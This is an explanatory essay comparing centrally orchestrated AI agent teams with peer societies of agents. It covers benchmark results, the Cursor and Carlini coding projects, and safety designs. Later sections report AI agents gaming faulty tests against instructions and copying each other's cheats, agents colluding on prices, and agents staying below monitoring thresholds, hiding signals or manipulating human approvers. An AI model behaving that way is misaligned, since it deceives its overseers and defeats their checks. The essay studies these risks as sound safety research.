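In financial research, orchestrated teams improved on the single agent by 80.8 per cent. A single agent tended to search the news, company filings and other sources in turn, and covered none of them well. In an orchestrated team, one agent could study news and regulation while another read the filings and a third looked at the company's operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. But peer teams, which had no orchestrator, did only about two percentage points worse, and even agents that never communicated reached about 55 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came from having several agents search at once.

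In web browsing, teams of peers did 9.2 per cent better than a single agent, while teams with an orchestrator did about the same as a single agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues suggest that peers do well when there are many possible paths to explore and nobody can tell in advance which are promising.

Every team design did worse than a single agent at Minecraft planning, by 39 to 70 per cent. To make a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. In a team, an orchestrator assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, and the team spent much of its budget on messages. Only the crafting needed its own agent, because looking up a recipe was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory.

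On command-line tasks, a single agent succeeded 34.4 per cent of the time, an independent team 35.0 per cent and an orchestrated team 27.8 per cent. Averaged over all benchmarks and team designs, working in a team lowered success by 0.3 per cent. But some teams did much better than a single agent and others much worse, depending mainly on whether agents could work on the parts of a task separately, as people can with the clicking dials of Simon's safe.

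### The 45 per cent rule

Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that teams tend to do worse than a single agent once that agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of a benchmark's tasks. They attribute this to a strong agent leaving less room for improvement while the overhead of coordination stays the same. The rule held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark they checked in software repair and command-line work.

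The rule has clear exceptions. Peer teams improved on a single agent that already completed 62.9 per cent of the office tasks, and orchestrated teams did worse at the command line, where the single agent was well below the threshold. The statistical evidence for the rule is also weaker than the paper implies. The rule depends on a term for how the benefit of extra agents shrinks as the single agent's score rises. When the researchers allowed for having only six benchmarks, this term was no longer clearly different from zero. A related term survived this check, but it shows only that a high single-agent score tends to go with high scores in general.

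Chance could also explain part of the pattern. Each score in software repair and command-line work comes from only 20 tasks, so it is uncertain by about 20 percentage points in either direction. If a single agent happens to score unusually high, almost any team will look worse by comparison.

The researchers built a formula to predict success from the model's ability, the task and the way the team coordinated. It accounted for about 37 per cent of the variation in success (R² = 0.373) on combinations they had not used to fit it. A much simpler formula, using only the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents, reached an R² of 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little. The full formula was better at ranking designs, picking the best one for 87 per cent of the combinations held back for testing, compared with 20 per cent for random choice and 54 per cent for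 a rule based on ability alone. But predicting success rates on a new kind of task remained difficult.

### Stronger models

The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. If the 45 per cent rule is right, teams should become less useful for the same tasks as models improve. Some later results fit this prediction. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared a single agent with a pair in which a planner wrote instructions for an executor. Both setups used the same model and tools. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the planner raised success by 6.8 percentage points on a business program in which many records depend on each other, partly because it explored the system before the executor acted. On another program, the single agent did slightly better. With a model that completed about 79 per cent of all tasks by itself, the planner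 made almost no difference, and the single agent was cheaper.

Memory may matter as much as ability. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, and an agent that reaches this limit has to compress its notes. In simulations for *OrchBench* (2026), raising the limit from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens reduced teams' average lead on a quality score from 0.302 to 0.007. With the higher limit, single agents outperformed teams on problems with up to 50 subtasks, but on problems with 100 they still had to compress their notes 240 times on average, and teams led by 0.362. A team can therefore help by dividing up what its members have to remember, even if no member is better at the work than a single agent.

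But a more capable model can still benefit from an orchestrator. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) studied agents that answer questions from data, and GPT-5.5 gained more from orchestration than any other model tested. Working alone, GPT-5.5 often answered before it had looked at any data. To test whether a bigger budget would be enough, the researchers rejected its premature answers and let it continue. It typically ran one action and then repeated an answer until the budget ran out. On one benchmark, it used the web in only 5 per cent of these runs, compared with 98 per cent of the orchestrated runs. Orchestration helped because a planner asked for specific evidence and other agents had to supply it. A single agent might achieve some of the same gain if it were instructed or trained differently, since the gain came from better goals and checks.

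An orchestrator also has to recognise how much help a task needs. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) found that systems that learn to organise agents automatically settled into fixed patterns. One used debating agents for 84.9 per cent of a set of science questions but only 79.2 per cent of a set of harder mathematics problems. In another, the controller chose a trivial single call 74.2 per cent of the time on a web-browsing benchmark. More flexible orchestration worked better in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), where an orchestrator that could start extra agents as needed solved 5 to 10 percentage points more visual puzzles than a fixed sequence of agents. The researchers chose its settings on the same 400 puzzles they used for the comparison, so the advantage may be smaller on new ones.

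*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, advises developers to use a single agent until they can identify a phase of broad exploration where parallel work is clearly better. It cites an estimate that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Coase's reasoning about firms applies here, since adding an agent makes sense only if its work is worth more than the effort of coordinating it.

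### How errors add up

A team's reliability depends on what happens to its members' mistakes. Suppose a job has four parts, each done by a different worker, and the result is useless if any part is wrong. If each worker independently fails 10 per cent of the time, all four succeed with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so the job fails about 34 per cent of the time. If a coordinator catches three in four errors and gets the workers to correct them, each part is wrong only 2.5 per cent of the time, and the job fails about 10 per cent of the time (1 − 0.975⁴).

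An orchestrator can also introduce errors. If it misreads the user's request, it may give every worker the same wrong instruction. The following figures assume that it does this on 5 per cent of jobs, except in the first two rows:

| Four workers who each fail 10% of the time | How often the job fails |
|---|---|
| No checks | 34% |
| Orchestrator catches three errors in four and never misleads the workers | 10% |
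| Orchestrator catches three errors in four | 14% |
| Orchestrator catches one error in four | 30% |
| Orchestrator only passes messages on | 38% |

The orchestrator that catches three errors in four makes the team more reliable as long as it misleads everyone on fewer than about 27 per cent of jobs. An orchestrator that only passes messages on makes the team less reliable than it would be without one.

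The fourth row may be realistic for a checker that runs on the same model as the workers, because it can rely on the same false assumptions that caused their mistakes. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) proves limits on how much a second approval can reduce errors, and the proof has to allow for correlated errors like these.

Kim, Gu and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and orchestrated teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the record of each run, of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not failure rates. Single agents already failed on about 53 per cent of tasks, so a 17-fold rise in failures would have been impossible. Independent teams failed on 63 per cent and orchestrated teams on 54 per cent, or about 1.2 and 1.0 times the single-agent rate.

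Agents often failed to use a fact that they or their teammates had already established. Single agents made this error at rates between 15.8 and 25.2 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent for orchestrated teams, where the orchestrator brought the findings together. Orchestration caused few new problems. The rate of misunderstood messages and similar failures was 1.8 per cent in orchestrated teams and 3.2 per cent in peer teams, but 12.4 per cent in hybrid teams, whose agents had to follow two sets of arrangements at once.

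### Does the hub check or only relay?

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, found that an error can spread faster in a team with a hub than in a mesh, where every agent reads every other agent's messages. They planted a random codeword in a team of five agents and counted how many agents repeated it over five rounds, with 20 trials for each arrangement. They then estimated the chance that an agent picks up the codeword in one round from one other agent that has it, which was 0.67 with a hub and 0.37 in a mesh.

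A mesh partly makes up for its lower rate because each agent can get the codeword from several others. An agent has a 37 per cent chance of getting it if one neighbour has it, 60 per cent if two do (1 − (1 − 0.37)²), and 75 per cent if three do. By the end, the codeword had reached all the agents in the teams with a hub and 98 per cent of those in the mesh.

These results do not contradict the scaling study, because the codeword was meaningless and no agent had a reason to reject it. The experiment measured how well a hub relays information, and a hub can relay false findings as quickly as true ones. To reduce errors, the hub has to check what it receives against something else, such as the original task, another worker's result or a test.

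Xie and colleagues also planted a more realistic error, an outdated but plausible notice that a data source had moved, in teams built with six popular software frameworks. In five of the six, every agent eventually adopted the error, even where the team included a reviewer, so calling an agent a reviewer was apparently not enough to make it check this claim. The error spread through both hub and mesh teams within a few messages, so the hub's advantage in speed was much less clear than in the codeword test.

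In the two frameworks with a hub, an error planted in the hub reached every agent, while one planted in a worker produced infection rates of only 10 and 16 per cent. A hub can therefore limit the damage from a bad worker, but the team has no safeguard against a bad hub. The hubs may not have detected the workers' errors, since they may simply not have repeated what the workers wrote.

In a further experiment with planted falsehoods, the researchers added software that split each message into claims, compared them with confirmed facts and blocked any that conflicted. In one team with a hub, the share of agents that adopted the falsehood fell from 80 to 4 per cent under the strictest setting. When the software could check claims but not block them, the final result was free of the falsehood in only 3 per cent of runs, hardly better than the 2 per cent with no protection. Checking helped only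 when the software could override the agents' messages, which is one of the defining powers of a central controller.

Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems, that a made-up fact or misdirected message can pass through many rounds before anything visibly fails. By then, it may be hard to tell which agent made the original mistake.

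### Cursor's browser

Short tests cannot show whether a team of agents will keep working together for weeks. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, tested this by having agents write a web browser from scratch. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes how the company began with agents of equal status. Each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that only one could change it at a time.

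Agents in this flat team held the file's lock for too long or forgot to release it, so twenty of them got through only about as much work as two or three. Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a change only if another agent had altered the file since it was read. That removed some of the delay, but the agents still chose small, safe changes and avoided the hard problems, because no agent was responsible for the whole project.

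A longer account, Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* (February 2026), shows that adding a leader was not enough either. Cursor first split the work among a planner, an executor that led the work, workers and a judge that decided whether to continue. The plan was too rigid, and the slowest worker delayed the rest. Cursor then gave the planning to the executor and removed the judge. The executor now had to plan, research, assign tasks, review code, merge changes and decide when the project was finished. It stopped at random, did the workers' jobs itself and declared the project complete too early. Lin concluded that the executor had too many roles at once.

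In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the user's whole request but writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which can do the same. Workers take single tasks, do not communicate with each other, and report to the planner that requested the work. Their reports include results, concerns and unexpected findings, so a planner can revise its plan without following every worker's progress. Hundreds of agents ran this way for about a week and produced more than a million lines of code.

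This design centralises goal-setting much more than checking. Cursor originally had an integrator agent check and merge all the work, but removed it because it became a bottleneck for hundreds of workers. The workers resolved conflicts between their changes themselves. Cursor also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors, because a single small mistake could halt the whole system while many agents tried to fix it. Lin reports that the error rate then stayed low and steady, and suggests a separate clean-up before each release.

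### Did the browser work?

Cursor said little in its first announcement about whether other people could run the browser. Two days later, a developer known as embedding-shapes reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) that the code did not compile, meaning a computer could not turn it into a working program. None of the latest 100 versions the developer examined compiled cleanly, and the project's automatic checks were failing. This makes Lin's account of a low and steady error rate harder to accept, at least for the version Cursor first released.

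Cursor soon added instructions for building the browser. The programmer Simon Willison followed them and got a working window, as he reports in a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026). Google's home page and his own site were legible and looked mostly right, with some obvious faults. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, describes the system as buggy, incomplete and expensive, and quotes a Cursor engineer who was not yet willing to replace Chrome with it. Lin later told Willison that the company wanted to observe how the agents behaved and had never meant the browser for everyday use.

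The project may not have needed so many agents. Embedding-shapes built a simpler browser in three days by directing a single agent. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, found that it displayed his site well apart from a missing image. It had 20,000 lines of code, while Cursor's had about 1.6 million. The two browsers had different features, and a skilled person guided the single agent throughout, in effect acting as its coordinator. Good human coordination may have greatly reduced the amount of code needed.

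### Sixteen agents without an orchestrator

At about the same time, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates code written by people into instructions for a computer. The agents worked on the same code without a coordinator (*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, 2026). Each agent chose what seemed the most obvious next problem and claimed it by creating a small file with the task's name. If two agents claimed the same task, the software that stored the code made the later one choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its work with the other agents' work, and a fresh session began.

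After two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and almost $20,000, the team had written 100,000 lines of code. The compiler could build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor and passed 99 per cent of most compiler test suites. It still had serious gaps. It relied on GCC, an established compiler, for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off.

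Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, which had to be nearly perfect because the agents would otherwise solve the wrong problem. Each failing test gave an agent a small, clear task, and a passing one showed that the task was done. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added stricter automatic checks that blocked changes that damaged existing code. The team therefore had a central standard of success, enforced by checks that could block any agent's changes, even though it had no coordinator.

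This arrangement failed when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel was one large task instead of hundreds of small tests. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

Carlini solved the problem by dividing it for the agents with a new test, which compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and only a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then worked, the selected files were fine, and if it failed, the test could narrow down which of them was responsible. Different agents could now work on different files and find different bugs. The agents had been able to share out work that was already in pieces, but Carlini found the new way to divide it. A capable orchestrator might have done the same.

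Some commenters quoted in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* made a similar point, that an engineer had to keep redesigning the tests and working around problems. Others objected that the model had probably learned from the code of existing compilers. If so, all sixteen agents started with much the same idea of how a compiler works, which would help explain how they could agree on a design without discussing it.

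### Why the two projects cannot settle the question

The projects differed in too many other ways for us to conclude that browsers need planners and compilers don't. Cursor's agents used mainly GPT-5.2 by the end, while Carlini's used Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor's flat team shared one file with one lock, so agents had to wait even when they wanted different tasks. Carlini's agents created a separate file for each task, so they blocked each other only when they wanted the same one. Part of Cursor's trouble may therefore have come from a poor locking system rather than the lack of a leader.

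The tasks also differed in how much feedback they provided. A program can check whether a compiler's output is correct, and GCC's output served as a reference. Many browser faults, such as a misplaced button, are easier for a person to see than for a test to detect. A team with weaker tests has a greater need for an agent that keeps track of the whole project.

Neither Cursor nor Carlini isolated the effect of team structure. Cursor changed its models and instructions along with its team structure, so any of these changes could explain why later versions did better. Carlini did not run the same project with an orchestrator. A controlled comparison would give the same model, tests and budget to a flat team, a team with planners and a single agent, and would repeat each run several times because one long run can succeed by luck.

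Cursor came closer to this in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, the company gave an old and a new version of its agent system the 835-page manual for SQLite, a widely used database program, and told each to build a compatible program. The agents had no access to the original code or the internet, and did not know about the test Cursor would use. After four hours, the new version passed between 73 and 85 per cent of the test, depending on the models, and the old one between 11 and 77 per cent. The new version later reached 100 per cent with every mix of models.

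Both versions had a hierarchy of planners, so the difference came from how the planners and workers coordinated. In the old version, two planners could unknowingly build the same thing in different ways. With the model Grok 4.5, the old version accumulated more than 70,000 conflicts between changes, compared with fewer than 1,000 in the new one, and Cursor had to pause it. In the new version, planners recorded their decisions in shared documents linked from the relevant code, and a neutral agent settled conflicts. These measures reduced the conflicts that the hierarchy had failed to prevent by itself.

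The best role for the strongest model is less clear. On web browsing, Kim, Gu and colleagues found that orchestrated teams did better with strong workers and a weak orchestrator than the other way round. Cursor saved money with the opposite arrangement. The SQLite project cost $1,339 with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and the cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker, compared with $5,153 when Opus did everything. The two findings may be compatible, because Composer wasn't a weak worker and scored about as well on benchmarks as the previous version of Opus.

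Cursor also revisited checking, which it had largely decentralised when it removed the integrator. It tried one reviewer that saw everything a worker had done, another that saw only the result, and a third that saw only the code as a whole. Each missed some errors, but together they were more reliable because their different information made them less likely to miss the same ones.

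## Whether a central controller or a society of agents is easier to keep safe

Cursor's reviewers were looking for honest mistakes. Checking is harder when an agent breaks its instructions to pass a test, or when every agent does its own job properly but the combined result is harmful. A safe system needs a way to notice such behaviour, stop it and establish who is accountable for it.

### One large failure or many small ones

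With a central controller, designers have one place to look for faults, and its developer is the obvious party to hold responsible if it does harm. But a flaw in the controller affects everything it controls. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o, for example, affected ChatGPT users everywhere, although OpenAI could also undo it for all of them. Similarly, in an AGI with something like Byrnes's steering subsystem, a badly chosen drive would shape whatever the rest of the system learned.

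In a society of agents, designers can limit what each member can do. If one agent creates invoices and another approves payments, neither can steal money alone. But the society's behaviour may not be traceable to any one member. Two agents that set prices for rival shops can each react sensibly to the other's last price and end up charging as much as a cartel would, even if neither owner told their agent to collude. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, describe this difficulty in assigning responsibility as a "problem of many hands".

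Suppose that a central controller and each of 100 independent agents have the same 1 per cent chance of a serious hidden flaw. A system that depends on the controller then has a 1 per cent chance of failing completely. In a society of the 100 agents, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is flawed (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), but each flawed agent spoils only its own hundredth of the work. The average damage is 1 per cent in both cases, though the society almost never fails completely. If one flawed agent can corrupt all the others, however, the society's chance of complete failure rises to 63 per cent. If all 100 agents run on the same model, they may share the same flaw from the start and be no safer than the controller.

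### General capability spread across many agents

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think that AGI may first appear in a society of this kind. According to their patchwork AGI hypothesis, general capability could arise from many less-than-general agents with complementary skills. In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One orchestrates the work, one searches for information, one extracts figures from company filings and one runs code.

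The main reason to expect this is economic. Most tasks do not need the most capable model, so businesses buy cheaper, specialised agents, and shared communication protocols make it easier for these agents to find and use each other. The network might become more general gradually as it gained skills, or suddenly when someone introduced a better orchestrator. It might not need an orchestrator if agents could buy skills from each other. The agents could also hire people for narrow jobs and set the objectives themselves.

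The hypothesis also relies on the weaknesses of single agents, and those weaknesses have shrunk. Tomašev and colleagues cited evidence that most models could handle only software tasks that take a person less than three hours, but the best models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The argument from cost still holds, but the experiments with teams suggest that extra agents often add little once a single agent is good enough.

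If patchwork AGI did emerge, tests of each agent could miss it. A dangerous task might require both searching a private database and running code. If one company's agent can do only the first and another's only the second, both will pass a safety test for the task unless someone tests them together. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest measuring what groups of agents can do that no member can do alone. They also suggest looking for clusters of agents that keep exchanging large amounts of information, since these might be turning into the core of a more general system. They accept that there may be no clear moment at which a patchwork becomes an AGI.

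### Rules for a market of agents

To make such a society safe, Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: the design of the market in which agents trade, minimum standards for each agent, continuous monitoring, and outside regulation. They hope the layers will fail for different reasons, so that if one misses a problem, another will catch it.

The market would be a sandbox, where people can monitor and restrict connections to the outside world. Every agent, including those created by other agents, would have a permanent identity linked to a legal owner. Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent would pay a deposit, which it would lose if an independent overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Automatic circuit breakers, like those on stock exchanges, would slow or stop trading if activity rose suspiciously fast. Agents would also pay for harming shared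 resources. For instance, an agent that added text to a shared database would pay a high fee if 95 per cent of the text repeated existing entries, because duplicates make searching slower and less accurate for everyone.

The monitors would keep some of their thresholds secret and change them, since agents could otherwise learn to stay just below them. Outside the market, insurers could charge more for risky agents, and the law could hold a group of agents liable as a unit, much as it does a company. Regulators would try to prevent any group from accumulating too much computing power.

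Tomašev and colleagues argue that a multi-agent system may be easier to govern than a single AGI because regulators could watch the interactions between agents instead of interpreting the hidden reasoning of one mind. That is an advantage if every interaction passes through the market, but on the open internet agents can communicate elsewhere, and even visible messages can contain hidden signals. Each agent's reasoning is also still as hard to interpret as any other model's. Many of the proposed safeguards don't fully exist yet. The sandbox also involves a difficult trade-off, because agents are useful only if they can affect the outside world.

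### How better communication could trigger coordination

Agents might start to coordinate across a whole platform even if none of them has changed. *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) shows how this could happen in a mathematical model. Pairs of agents repeatedly choose whether to go ahead or defer, as two programmers might when they both want to edit the same file. If both go ahead, each loses 1 point. If both defer, each gets 3. If only one goes ahead, that agent gets 6 and the other gets 2, so an agent can gain by going ahead whenever the other defers. If they can't tell whose turn it is and each looks after its own score, they settle into going ahead half the time and average only 2.5 points. If they can reliably take opposite roles, they average 4.

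In the model, they can learn to do this from each other's records. Every agent has a record that reflects how often it has gone ahead in the past, and each agent in a pair gets a noisy view of how the two records compare. The one that seems to have gone ahead more often does so again, which adds to its record and makes the same choice more likely next time. But records also fade. Whether roles emerge depends on the loop gain, which is a product of four things:

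loop gain = persistence of records × agents' skill at reading them × quality of the platform's signals and pairings × strength of the convention

Small differences between agents fade if the loop gain is below 1. If it is above 1, they grow until the population splits into agents that usually go ahead and agents that usually defer. At a gain of 0.6, a small difference shrinks by about a third over the typical lifetime of a record. If the platform then halves the noise in its signals, the gain doubles to 1.2, and the same difference grows by about a fifth. Pairing agents with opposite records, instead of at random, would also double the gain. Neither change would alter any agent's score on an individual test.

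Real platforms have many kinds of task, and in the model each has its own threshold. Roles may appear one after another or, if the thresholds are close together, almost all at once. The spread of the agents' records gives some warning because it increases before a split, reaching twice its background level at a gain of 0.5 and ten times that level at 0.9. Someone who could see the records could therefore estimate how close the platform was to the threshold. But the platform's operator controls the records, and Puelma Touzel points out that it has little incentive to share them or to give up efficient coordination for the sake of monitoring.

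This result comes from equations and simulations of very simple agents, not from experiments with language models. The model assumes that agents display their records honestly and that they gain by taking different roles. If agents are too poor at reading the signals, even the best pairings cannot produce stable roles. A division of labour is also not dangerous in itself, since most users would be glad if one agent wrote code while another reviewed it. Still, the model gives a specific reason to retest a platform after changing how its agents communicate.

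### When agents copy a cheat

Agents in a society can keep each other honest only if they resist copying each other's bad behaviour. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this for reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, with predictions and analyses fixed in advance, involving 20,111 agents and six frontier models.

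Each agent had to write a program, but one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Agents were instructed not to use tricks to pass the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by recognising the test's input and returning the incorrect answer needed to pass.

Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 agents that shared a record of their programs. An automatic check marked each program in the record as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 per cent of agents cheated. The likely cause of this higher rate was a sentence explaining that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated with that sentence, and only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it.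 Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

The 94 per cent comes from live teams, where a problem that tempted one agent may have tempted its teammates too. In another experiment, Vaid avoided this difficulty by choosing how many accepted cheats each agent saw:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
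|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours, but not whether the system had accepted it. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so it can't have directly inspired most of the early cheating. Failure may have contributed, since in a separate experiment 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while none did when the record was empty. Cheating also depended heavily on the problem, and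 on a second one all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

### Can agents keep each other honest?

In Xie and colleagues' earlier experiments, planted errors spread through teams of agents, but the agents often had no reason to reject them. Vaid's agents were all instructed not to cheat, yet many did after seeing another agent cheat. This is a reason to doubt that the members of a society will correct each other.

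Catching the cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one of them in the record also cheated. The record may have shown them how, since no honest program could pass the faulty test. Agents were also less likely to copy a cheat that had lost its approval. The share who copied it fell from 96 to 68 per cent when a note said that an audit had reversed its acceptance and penalised the cheater. Removing rejected cheats from the record might work better, though Vaid did not test this.

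Honest agents had more influence if they spoke up early. When the record showed one agent cheating, with no label on the cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team's chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings to 2. But if the system had already accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label. Agents can therefore help to check each other, but much less effectively once an official check has approved a cheat.

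This is partly a failure of central control. The automatic check was the only part of the team whose verdict applied to everyone, and its flaw spread because the agents tended to copy accepted work. The unlabelled networks show that cheating can also spread without such a verdict. To get the benefits of a society, a designer would need both a reliable check and agents that don't copy everything that seems to work.

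Choosing the right model may reduce cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in another group's study, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting. About four-fifths of Vaid's agents used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so it is still uncertain how often agents would copy other kinds of misconduct.

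Handing the work to a new agent also seems to limit the damage. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on 70 per cent of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent for agents that started with an empty record. New agents that took over with only the earlier agent's notes cheated on 39 per cent.

### Separating powers among agents

Some researchers would rely less on agents' willingness to correct each other and more on a formal division of authority. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) objects to systems in which one agent plans a task, carries it out and judges the result. Ruan would divide these powers into legislation, execution and adjudication, as many constitutions do, and enforce the division on a blockchain, a shared ledger designed so that nobody can secretly alter it. Ruan's organisation is developing such a blockchain,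 so it has an interest in the proposal.

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) applies this idea to agents with different owners. Agents propose ways to divide a task and rank the proposals in a vote. A proposal needs at least five sponsors, and 60 per cent of the agents have to take part. The winning plan becomes a contract written in code, which ordinary software enforces. A panel of people can freeze agents, penalise their owners and amend the constitution. The agents decide what work to do but have no power over the rules for judging it.

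Ruan and Zhang expect that if every owner has to answer for an agent's behaviour, the whole society will stay in line with what people want. The two price-setting agents are a problem for this idea because both owners may have done nothing wrong. Ruan and Zhang describe an experiment with 50 to 1,000 agents to test the design, but they had not yet chosen its main model. They acknowledge that the system has no defence left if the human judges are corrupt and most agents are hostile. A flaw in a widely used model could also affect agents on both sides of a check, so the separated powers would not be independent in practice.

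*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) describes another design, in which agents can propose actions but cannot change the rules that govern them. A human engineer drafts the rules, and two other people have to sign them. An attacker who takes over an agent therefore cannot rewrite the rules, but the agent could still report false information about its situation, which would lead a good rule to produce the wrong decision. To prevent this, the important facts have to come from other parts of the system.

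There is some experimental evidence that outside enforcement works better than written rules alone. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with two firms, each run by a language model. In every round, the firms chose how much of two products to make, and the price of each product fell as its total output rose. The firms could not message each other, but they could still collude if each specialised in one product and left the other to its rival.

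The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions. Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs with no rules against it, and still occurred in 44.4 per cent when the firms' instructions included a written ban. In the third condition, one program checked the public market data for signs of collusion, and another issued warnings, fines and temporary suspensions according to published rules. Severe collusion then occurred in 5.6 per cent of runs.

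Enforcement of this kind works through incentives, so the firms do not have to care about the rules. It should deter collusion if

chance of detection × penalty ≥ extra profit from colluding

If collusion earns a firm an extra £100 and the chance of detection is 25 per cent, the penalty has to be at least £400 to deter it. But firms may learn to avoid detection instead of giving up collusion. The program penalised firms for specialising and for dominating the market in a product, and the researchers used the same two signs to measure collusion. Some firms may just have learned to stay below the thresholds, a risk that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge. Total profits fell by about 16 per cent, which suggests a real change in the market, but fines may account for part of the fall.

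### Who writes the rules?

All these proposals bring back some central authority. In the simulated market, the enforcement system meets the tests for a central controller when it comes to checking. Information about both firms converged on it, it could suspend either firm, and severe collusion was common without it. It did not set the firms' goals or tell them how much to produce. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say the alignment problem moves from many agents to "a single institutional object". A companion paper, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), proposes adding this enforcement layer to the software that connects each agent to its tools and memory.

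In AgentCity, people write the constitution, and the agents cannot change it. Four "clerk" agents with fixed powers register members, run the debates, supply evidence and turn decisions into code. Ruan and Zhang assume that these clerks are trustworthy, although a dishonest one could do serious damage. Tomašev and colleagues accept that their market also needs some central enforcement, and warn that powerful people or the patchwork AGI itself might take control of it. They could then disable the safeguards or use them against others.

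People may be too slow to oversee these institutions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that existing institutions are built on the assumption that oversight at human speed is enough, while agents may soon interact with each other more than people do. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a capable system could overwhelm or manipulate the people who must approve its actions. Automatic safeguards can respond faster, but people still have to decide in advance what those safeguards should look for.

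A narrow authority is at least easier to inspect than an AGI. The program that detected collusion used fixed thresholds and no language model, so a person could read all of its rules. But it could recognise only what those thresholds measured, and the faulty test in Vaid's experiments was also a simple automatic check. For more complicated tasks, Tomašev and colleagues expect to need AI judges, which could assess work that no fixed rule covers. These judges would need protection from manipulation by the agents they assessed, and each would be another capable model that could make mistakes.
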